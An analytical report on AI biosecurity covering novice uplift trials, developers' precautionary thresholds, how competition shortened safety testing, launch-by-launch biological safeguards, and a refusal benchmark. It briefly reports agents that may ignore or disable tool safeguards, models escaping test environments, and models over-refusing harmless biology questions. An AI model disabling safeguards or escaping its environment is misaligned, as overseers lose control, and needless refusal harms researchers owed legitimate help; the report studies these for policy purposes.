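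The trial makes a real attack look too easy in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. But it also makes an attack look too hard, because a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks, work with others or become better at using the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

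Active Site said that it was committed to repeating the study. By early December 2026 it had not reported a second round.

### Results from newer models

The trial tested the models of mid-2025, and researchers from SecureBio and RAND have since asked how far those models caused the poor results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who had ordered materials as having ordered the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench.

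But many of those 56 had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a combination of materials and a method in their last attempt that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the bench from 21% to 41%. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41% is probably higher than the whole group would have achieved with suitable materials and a suitable method. Even so, the models' bad advice clearly accounted for some of the failures, and better models can correct it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and handled poorly written questions better.

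The largest measured effect comes from tasks done on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of biology problems. For one set, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper at the start, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices' lack of skill may still have limited the results.

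Models also help trained biologists. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested PhD-level biologists for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. Those with a model earned 64% of the available marks for written protocols and plans, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

In August 2026, Anthropic went further, writing that its assessments showed Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". A month later, in the system card for the next version, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training. The two statements may be consistent, since the August one did not specify how skilled the malicious user would be. But they show how much the company's conclusion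 depends on the kind of attacker it has in mind.

Newer models are still weak at some parts of running a research project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria that the researchers drew from what the laboratory actually decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, so a knowledgeable user might get much more out of them than a novice.

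No completed wet-lab trial of comparable size has tested novices using late-2026 models. The evidence that these models would help more in a laboratory is strong enough to warrant concern, but it is indirect.

### AI agents with biological design tools

Most of these tests examine a general-purpose model alone or with a human user. AI agents pose a different danger when combined with biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems that predict or generate proteins, genes and other biological sequences.

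Many of these tools require programming and a good knowledge of biology. An AI agent can choose the tool, prepare its inputs and explain its outputs, which would let people use tools they could not run themselves. It may also help experts design and improve biological agents more dangerous than those they could produce alone. The Frontier Model Forum describes these two effects as a lower barrier to entry and a higher ceiling of harm. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* observes that AI agents can already carry out some design workflows by themselves, and that experts can use them to test many more designs than before.

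SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares AI agents with biologists who have PhDs and at least two years of coding experience. On computer tasks with well-documented procedures, frontier models consistently matched or beat the biologists. Chan and colleagues report that in three laboratory checks, code written by one of OpenAI's models directed a robot that assembled DNA correctly. If robots take over more of the bench work, a novice's lack of manual laboratory skill will be less of a barrier to misuse.

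A developer that tests its model without AI-enabled biological tools can underestimate how dangerous the model is. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may ignore or disable safeguards built into the tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 such tools. Of those assessed in detail and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. New tools will also appear after a model's release, so even a thorough test covers only the tools that exist at the time.

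### When a developer cannot rule the danger out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards because, as it later put it, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model could help a novice make a weapon. It had no proof that the model could do so. OpenAI took a similar precautionary approach to ChatGPT agent.

Under the precautionary rule, uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is itself a reason to add safeguards. If safeguards required proof of danger, a company could release each model without them until a long trial produced a clear result. The precautionary rule may lead a company to restrict a model that would have been harmless, which would block some legitimate research with no safety benefit.

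The rule also explains why developers still use quick tests. While models did worse than experts on written questions, a developer could use the scores to argue that the danger was low. Once models overtook the experts, the scores no longer supported that argument, and a developer without better evidence had to assume that the danger might be real. Anthropic now treats its most capable models as able to help novices, without trying to establish whether they are. Because the safeguards for that threshold are already in place, it may spend less time determining whether a new model has crossed it.

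The company is less cautious in its reasoning about new kinds of weapon, the more destructive of the two dangers. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace a world-leading specialist, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only considerable expertise would catch. It still restricted access to some dual-use biology. But its conclusion rests largely on the opinions of a small group of reviewers, which is limited evidence for ruling out such a serious danger.

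### Epoch AI's critique

A few weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4, Ho and Berg published a review of eight developers' biological tests. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, because the tests did not provide strong evidence of safety either.

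Much of Ho and Berg's criticism is that outsiders can learn little from the results. In Anthropic's planning study, for example, the control group, which had only the internet, scored 25%, and the company set its threshold for serious concern at five times that score, or 125%. Nobody could reach that threshold if the maximum score were 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether the threshold made sense. Secrecy can keep dangerous details from attackers, but Ho and Berg doubt that it explains an omission like this one.

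Developers rarely ran one another's tests. OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, yet outsiders could not tell how it would have performed in Anthropic's planning study. Without a shared test, a company that applies strong safeguards cannot easily show that its rival's model needs them too.

The wet-lab trial has since provided some of the additional physical evidence that Ho and Berg called for, but its confidence interval is too wide to overturn their main conclusion. They had written that even such studies might not settle the question.

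### The argument from hands-on skill

Some critics think developers worry too much about written answers. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from working beside a mentor, and that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and the senses. A chatbot can't pass on this tacit knowledge in words, because people acquire it by practice. The low success rates in the wet-lab trial support this view. So does the fact that participants in both groups chose YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as the most helpful resource.

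Yet the trial also weakens the argument. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye, but 55% of the control group managed it without AI or a mentor. Success was much rarer on the DNA task, but that task involved a good deal of reasoning that a better model could do. Tacit knowledge is a real obstacle, but the trial suggests that it is smaller for some tasks than critics assumed, and that bad advice caused some of the failures that had looked like poor manual skill.

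A second objection is that the necessary laboratories are, according to virologists quoted by Ho and Berg, "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed". The trial cannot test this because it gave every participant a laboratory. The objection applies strongly to a lone amateur but much less to someone who already works in a suitable laboratory, as many people do. Such a person would probably have some hands-on skill too.

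Sceptics have also questioned whether AI can design new viruses. The viruses made with the Evo models infect only bacteria, and Chan and colleagues know of no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (December 2026), eukaryote, a pseudonymous writer with academic experience of viruses that infect bacteria, compared the result to a slight variation on a famous poem, written by a language model that has read many copies of it. The comparison is a fair warning against treating the work as proof that AI can invent a pathogen, but eukaryote still wants the research to stop because the ability might come later.

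Even if the sceptics are right about today's novices, the case for complacency is weak, because trained people could be the first to gain dangerous help and a trial with novices would not detect this. Trials with expert teams will be harder to run because the teams are difficult to recruit, success at something new is difficult to score, and the research needs closer supervision.

### How rivalry affects the tests

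Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to an article on the wet-lab trial's lessons that one of the trial's researchers wrote for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, which a frontier developer can easily afford, but it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company that waited for such a trial before every release would fall several models behind, so competition pushes developers towards question sets and short exercises with experts.

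Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it also means the company decides, under commercial pressure, which models get the slower tests.

Competition can bias a developer's judgment of whether its model has crossed a threshold, as well as its choice of test. Declaring a threshold crossed brings expensive safeguards, frustrated customers and perhaps a delay. Ho and Berg point out that developers therefore have an incentive to test too little or under-report what they find, and they suggest placing more trust in outside evaluators. No one cited here has shown that a company did this deliberately, but a team with two weeks left can also choose, in good faith, a test that is too easy to pass.

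A company that must strengthen safeguards only on proof of danger saves money by not looking for it. The precautionary rule requires stronger safeguards unless the company can rule the danger out, which gives it a reason to pay for a trial that might show the model is safe. But the company may then be tempted to read too much into a negative result. The wet-lab trial found "no significant difference", yet its results were compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate, and a smaller trial would be even more likely to miss a real effect.

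As with capability thresholds, it helps to decide in advance what result would count as dangerous. The METR post suggests that a difference of 15 percentage points in a future trial would help clarify the consequences for policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, though this is only their opinion.

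Sharing a trial reduces the competitive disadvantage of testing. The industry's own body helped pay for the 2025 study, and no company had to hold back a model while its rivals went ahead. However, participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so the result could not show whose model was the most dangerous.

One METR proposal is to run such trials about every six months and use them to check the quick tests that companies apply to each model. Between trials, a company might release a model that turns out to need stronger safeguards, and would then have to tighten them. This is tolerable only if the risk in the meantime is low and the company still controls the model, which rules out open-weight releases. The company also needs to have built the stronger safeguards before a trial finds danger, because classifiers for biological and similar weapons probably took teams of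 engineers months to develop.

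## Have safeguards been in place before the models that needed them?

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have generally had biological safeguards running on launch day for the models they thought might help a novice make a weapon, though with little time to spare. Anthropic also overlooked a large gap in its coverage for eleven months, and by November 2026 it was holding back new models because its filters were not good enough.

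The companies had ample warning of the problem. On 25 July 2023, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee what Anthropic had found in six months of research with biosecurity specialists. He said that AI systems at the time could supply some of the specialised knowledge needed to make a bioweapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from recent progress, he saw a substantial risk that systems built two to three years later would supply all the missing knowledge.

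The forecast put the danger between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In May 2025, Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out its model seriously helping novices, and OpenAI took a similar view of its product in July. The forecast was close to both companies' later conclusions and gave them about two years to build classifiers and secure their weights.

### The alarm over Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff at Anthropic warned Amodei that people might use the model to help create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Bloomberg Businessweek reported this in a profile of Amodei that May, which also appeared as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025).

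The warning came at a bad time for Anthropic's business. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a strong open-weight model, in January. xAI launched Grok 3 on 17 February, and OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February.

Members of Anthropic's frontier red team, who test models for dangerous abilities, were at a security conference in California. They gathered in a hotel room with biosecurity experts from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and began running tests, while Amodei joined by video. The staff offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours to keep to the schedule. Amodei recalled telling them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." He asked them to take the time to test the model properly.

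After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than staff had feared. Anthropic released it on 24 February, a little later than planned, and Amodei called the delay "painful" given the competition. The news site Hvylya, citing an investigation by TIME, puts the delay at ten days and says the results of a controlled trial had prompted the concern. The two accounts are compatible if the tests took a week and the launch took a few more days. If the ten-day figure is right, xAI launched Grok 3 during the delay.

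This is the clearest known case of a developer delaying a launch over biological misuse while rivals were releasing models, but the delay was short. Anthropic waited days for a test result, and because the model had not reached the ASL-3 threshold, it did not have to wait longer for safeguards. If the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required stronger protections, which the company did not put into use until May. Until then, it would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or keep it off the market. This episode doesn't show whether Amodei would have accepted a three-month delay as readily as a one-week delay.

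The case also depends heavily on the chief executive's judgement. The staff who had raised the alarm, or their colleagues, offered to compress the tests into three days to protect the release date, and in February 2025 the chief executive turned them down. Three days may have been enough, but people who want to help their company will tend to make such offers.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now expected to cross their thresholds soon. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that its next model might well require ASL-3 safeguards. In the system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, OpenAI wrote that its models were nearly able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

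### Shorter tests at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Staff and outside testers said they now had days rather than months to examine models. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which was released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competition.

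Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, initially labelled "experimental", Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 models on 5 April, and OpenAI launched o3 on 16 April. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below its threshold for biological and similar weapons in its own tests, so under its framework the model did not need stronger safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is partly convincing, since written question sets take little time to run. But automation does not make it quick to train special versions of a model on biological material, which OpenAI had promised to do to see how dangerous its models could become if someone were determined to misuse them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and less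 capable model.

The report is the most direct evidence that competition shortened safety tests at a frontier developer, because people who did the testing described the cut and the reason for it. But it relies on anonymous sources, and it does not show that o3 was dangerous or that longer tests would have found anything.

OpenAI nevertheless had some safeguards ready early. It judged o3 below its High threshold in biology, but wrote two months later that it had already applied first versions of its planned protections to o3 and other current models. The company used these launches to improve its technical systems and to "work out the kinks" in how its staff reviewed suspicious cases. A developer that practises on a less dangerous model has less to build before releasing a more dangerous one, so it can protect the public without delaying that release. In April 2025, OpenAI seems to have spent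 less time testing how dangerous o3 was, but to have protected it more strongly than its own rules required.

### Claude Opus 4 and the security edit

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards when it launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could drop this precaution and return to the lower standard it had used for earlier models if later tests showed that the model didn't need such strict protection (Perrigo, 2025, *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*).

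This launch is not known to have been delayed. For at least three months, Anthropic had expected to need the safeguards, and it had begun strengthening them in advance. Its rivals were also active that month, with OpenAI introducing Codex, a coding agent, on 16 May and Google holding its annual developer conference on 20 May.

The security half of ASL-3 is more disputed. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the standard for protecting the model's weights. The earlier version required protection against theft by the company's own employees, among others. The new version no longer covered "sophisticated insiders", by which Anthropic meant people who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights.

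Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic for quietly weakening its own requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. He also doubted that the change was small. Anthropic had not said how many employees had access to systems that process model weights, or exactly what counted as such a system. If most technical staff had this access, the standard would no longer cover many of the people best placed to steal a model.

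Anthropic presented the change as minor, and it can be defended. Some engineers must handle the weights to do their jobs, and stopping a trusted engineer from copying them is among the hardest problems in computer security. The standard had never covered the most capable state hackers either. A company that finds it has promised too much can rewrite the promise, break it or delay the product. Rewriting it publicly before the launch is more honest than falsely claiming to meet it.

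Which reading is right depends on whether Anthropic's controls would have met the old standard on 22 May, which outsiders could not check. If they would have, the edit only tidied the wording. If not, the company changed a rule that might otherwise have delayed its most important launch of the year. The timing favours Greenblatt's reading, because a company with no deadline could have explained the change first and invited objections.

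The edit left untouched the classifiers that Anthropic had built for the launch, though these would not restrain a thief with a stolen copy.

### A gap in the ASL-3 classifiers

Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and it uses the results in training. From May 2025 until April 2026, it ran no blocking biological classifiers on any of these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarised a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026.

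About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the relatively unskilled attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop. The company also failed to log the traffic for review, so its ordinary monitoring could not have caught misuse at the time.

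When Anthropic found the gap, it had one of its models search every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and most of the rest came from exercises in which contractors were paid to probe for weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations whose content might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

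Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. That is plausible, since most of the conversations were short and the search covered all of them, though it relied on an AI model to recognise disguised requests. However, Anthropic also wrote that finding the gap pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low.

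A smaller failure followed on the same platforms. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outsider's tip, not from its own monitoring, that a few contractors were using models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip.

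The ASL-3 safeguards were ready on time for the public but reached 50,000 other people eleven months late. There is no sign that competition caused the delay. It looks like an ordinary engineering mistake, and a longer wait before launch would have helped only if someone had thought to check the contractor platforms. The episode is known because Anthropic disclosed it, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other developers may have had fewer failures, or they may not have looked as hard for them.

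### OpenAI's warning and the summer of 2025

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology. It said it would not release such a model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. The plan combined the usual layers of safeguards with tests in which experts would try to defeat the whole system.

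The first launch under these rules came 29 days later, on 17 July, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. Its safeguards included a classifier that picked out conversations about biology and a slower model that judged whether an answer was dangerous. No delay is known, which fits OpenAI's early start with o3.

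xAI had launched Grok 4 eight days earlier, on 9 July. It published no system card at the time. The one it published on 20 August described filters that screened users' requests for content related to biological and chemical weapons, which leaves open how much of that protection was running on launch day. OpenAI therefore applied its strictest biological safeguards within days of a rival's launch that offered the public no such assurance. Whatever pressure it felt from Grok 4, it did not drop them.

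OpenAI had planned to release an open-weight model in mid-July 2025. On 11 July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas, because nobody can take weights back once they are public. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models on 5 August, about three weeks late. It had filtered some dangerous material out of the training data, then retrained a copy to be as harmful as possible in biology to see what an attacker might achieve. The copy did not reach OpenAI's High threshold.

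Google took longer over Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends more time on hard problems. When it announced Deep Think on 20 May, Google said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and would start with a small group of trusted testers. It released Deep Think to paying subscribers on 1 August. By then the model had reached an early-warning level for biological and similar weapons in Google's tests, which Google sets below the actual threshold, and Google added safeguards as a precaution. The ten weeks between announcement and release can't all be counted as a safety delay, since companies often announce products before they are finished.

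Between May and August 2025, three developers came close enough to their thresholds to add protections, and each did so by launch day. Good intentions were only part of the reason. Classifiers had become cheap enough to run, the companies had seen the thresholds coming, and none of them had to hold back a finished product for months. Later launches were easier. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High when it came out on 7 August, using safeguards it had already built for ChatGPT agent.

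### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its next, much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and software infrastructure providers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer the same level of ability to all its users eventually, once it had developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. The main worry was hacking, but biological misuse was also a concern. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside writer's summary of Anthropic's assessment, the model had probably crossed CB-1, the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons. Anthropic used improved classifiers and controlled who could be exempt from them.

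General release came in early June, about two months later, with Claude Fable 5. Sarah Constantin's account of the company's costly decisions puts the wait at four months, possibly because it includes time before April. Most of the wait was for cybersecurity safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how long a developer would delay a model for biology safeguards alone.

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that its existing biological filter, which blocked a narrow range of weapons-related requests, might no longer be enough, because well-funded attackers might seek help with dangerous research and models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Fable 5's underlying model outperformed specialised AI systems at predicting a property of a virus used in gene therapy, though Anthropic had not trained it for that task.

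Anthropic released Fable 5 before it had a filter precise enough to distinguish dangerous research from legitimate research that resembles it, so it sent most requests about biology or chemistry to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It later estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by "weeks or months".

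The broad filter removed much of the company's conflict between speed and safety, but it did so by limiting biologists' access to the new model. Programmers and office workers got that model in June, while the filter often sent people who asked about biology, including patients trying to understand a laboratory result, to the old one. On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests. It still diverted requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers were still waiting for the new model long after everyone else had it.

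Blocking a whole field is a better answer to competitive pressure than launching with a weak filter, and it may be the most useful precedent. It works only for a company that can do it without losing most of its customers. Anthropic reported that all its classifiers together affected fewer than 5% of sessions, so the commercial cost was small. A company that sold mainly to drug makers could not do the same. Nor could a company that published its model's weights, because users could run the model without the filter.

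On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the version with some safeguards lifted for vetted users) after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It later restored access. Because the government imposed the suspension, it is not evidence of what Anthropic would do by choice.

A second change of wording makes it harder to tell whether Fable 5 had the safeguards it needed. In the June system card, Anthropic judged that the underlying model did not reach CB-2, its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. CB-2 had once applied to any model that could "significantly help" such people. By August, as The Next Web points out, it applied instead to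 models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, which Anthropic said its models could not do.

Under the old wording, the model would have been at or very near the threshold. The new wording may be better, because most programmes to develop new weapons are probably limited by a shortage of experts. But as in May 2025, Anthropic eased a rule at about the time its model was close to triggering it. The practical effect was smaller this time, because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology. That went well beyond the filter it had used for CB-1 models, whichever side of the threshold it thought Fable 5 was on.

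In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and again held its judgement about CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Claude Opus 5.5 followed that month, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. At this pace, a developer has about two months to improve a classifier before it releases its next top model.

### The release pause of November 2026

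On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused public releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

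Amodei did not say whether the weak classifiers concerned biology, cybersecurity or both. Fable 5's classifiers cover both, along with attempts to copy the model's abilities, so biology may well be involved. But Johnson discusses the announcement mainly in connection with hacking, after a summer when models from several companies escaped their test environments. The pause therefore can't be counted as a delay over biological misuse, but it does show that a leading developer had models ready before it had the filters it wanted for them.

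Much of the coverage confused the release pause with another decision in the same essay. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described that delay as a pause in releasing the model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes the two. The training delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and it has a provisional end date. The release pause will last until the classifiers improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the release pause as a decision about new advanced models in general.

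Both decisions left existing products on the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement. Amodei gave no start date for the pause, so the company may have adopted it after that launch or delayed the launch because of it.

Rivals were still releasing models that month. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, having repaired a fault in the model's refusals in the preceding weeks, after SecureBio's early tests. Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis (November 2026) in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Both launches came before Amodei's announcement, so they cannot have been attempts to exploit it. They also don't show that either company's biological safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, though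 over alignment rather than biological misuse.

It is unclear how much the delays hurt Anthropic. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the company had been listed for less than two weeks, and there were rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in breaking encryption, so the rise may have had little to do with the delays.

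The six-week training delay may also give the teams building safeguards much less than six weeks of extra time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue, though Lifland thought this estimate somewhat too low. The teams may gain more from another of Anthropic's decisions in the essay, which was to move more than 100 technical employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

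### The launches compared

| Model | Launch | Biological safeguards at launch | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Ordinary safeguards, after tests put it below the ASL-3 threshold | About 7 to 10 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Google judged it below its threshold | None known |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | First version of OpenAI's High safeguards, though judged below High | None known; testing time reportedly cut |
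| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | ASL-3, but no classifiers on contractor platforms | None known |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Unclear; xAI described filters in August | None known |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | High safeguards | None known |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Extra safeguards after an early warning | Part of the 10 weeks after its announcement |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | Filtered training data; judged below High | About 3 weeks |
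| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, selected partners only | Improved classifiers and restricted access | At least 2 months until general release of Fable 5, mainly over cybersecurity |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Most biology requests sent to an older model | "Weeks or months" avoided by using a broad filter |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | High safeguards, with refusals repaired before launch | None known |
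| Next frontier Claude models | On hold | Misuse classifiers below Anthropic's own standard | No end date |

Twelve cases from four developers can't establish how many days of testing a developer loses when a rival launches a model. All four had strong competitors throughout, so there is no launch without competitive pressure for comparison. The cases are also limited to those that became public. Companies have more reason to disclose that they waited than that they skipped a test, and short internal waits may leave no record. Five of the twelve cases concern Anthropic, and much of the information about them comes from Anthropic itself.

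A single case can still disprove a general claim. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet over biology while its rivals were launching models, so competition does not always stop a developer from holding a model back. The contractor gap shows that a safeguard may not cover everyone from the day a company announces it.

Where biology was clearly the reason for a delay and the dates are known, developers waited days or a few weeks, usually to finish a test. When a proper safeguard would have taken longer to build, Anthropic launched without it by blocking nearly all of biology. No developer in the table has yet had to choose between delaying a finished model for months over biology alone and releasing it with a safeguard it knew was too weak.

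## How much do safeguards differ between developers, and what does the weakest one change?

When one company's model refuses a request, the user can try another company's, whether they are an attacker seeking help with a biological weapon or a biologist working on a vaccine. A strict developer prevents less harm than its own tests suggest if attackers switch, and it loses customers if biologists do. Both effects depend on how much the companies' safeguards differ.

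### SecureBio's benchmark

SecureBio, whose early tests found the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, has built a benchmark to measure the differences between developers' safeguards. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) describes 542 prompts that 15 experts with PhDs wrote by hand and approved by consensus after three rounds of review.

The prompts fall into three tiers of risk. The top tier has 249 prompts on a narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and SecureBio thinks models in general use should refuse to answer these for anyone. Another 149 concern research with both legitimate uses and a notable potential for misuse. Models should answer these for verified researchers but not for the public. The last 144 are harmless, and models should always answer them. Many of these are deliberately close to the boundary, such as requests for general or widely known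 information about a risky subject.

Each model gets two scores. The refusal score is the share of the 398 prompts in the upper two tiers that the model or its developer's filters decline. The answer score is the share of the harmless prompts that get a real answer. A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal score and an answer score of zero, so neither score means much alone.

Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. Three smaller AI models then voted on whether each reply contained what the prompt asked for. An answer with a warning still counted as an answer. Nobody graded the answers for accuracy, so a low refusal score shows that a model will discuss dangerous subjects, but not how much it would help an attacker.

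The prompts were also plain requests, with no attempt to get round the safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that how well safeguards withstand such attempts varies greatly by company and area of risk.

### Scores by developer

The table gives the scores of one model from each of six developers, along with OpenAI's larger open-weight model and the three Mistral models in the study. SecureBio retested four of the models on 2 July 2026.

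| Model | Refusal score, first test | Refusal score, July | Answer score, first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | 47.1% | – | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai, open-weight) | 33.4% | – | 98–100% |
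| Mistral's three models | 9–10% | – | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | – | 98–100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal score (96.4%) and the lowest answer score (76.3%). The harmless prompts that Anthropic's strictest models refused were mostly near the boundary, so these models were not refusing all biology questions. They were also more likely than other companies' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

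A company's name does not reliably predict how any one of its models behaves. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1% of the hazardous prompts, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 only 28.1%, because the company reserves its strongest protections for its most capable models. That is defensible, since a weak model may provide little useful help even when it answers freely. Many of the other low-scoring models were also old or small. Low scores are most worrying in models near the frontier.

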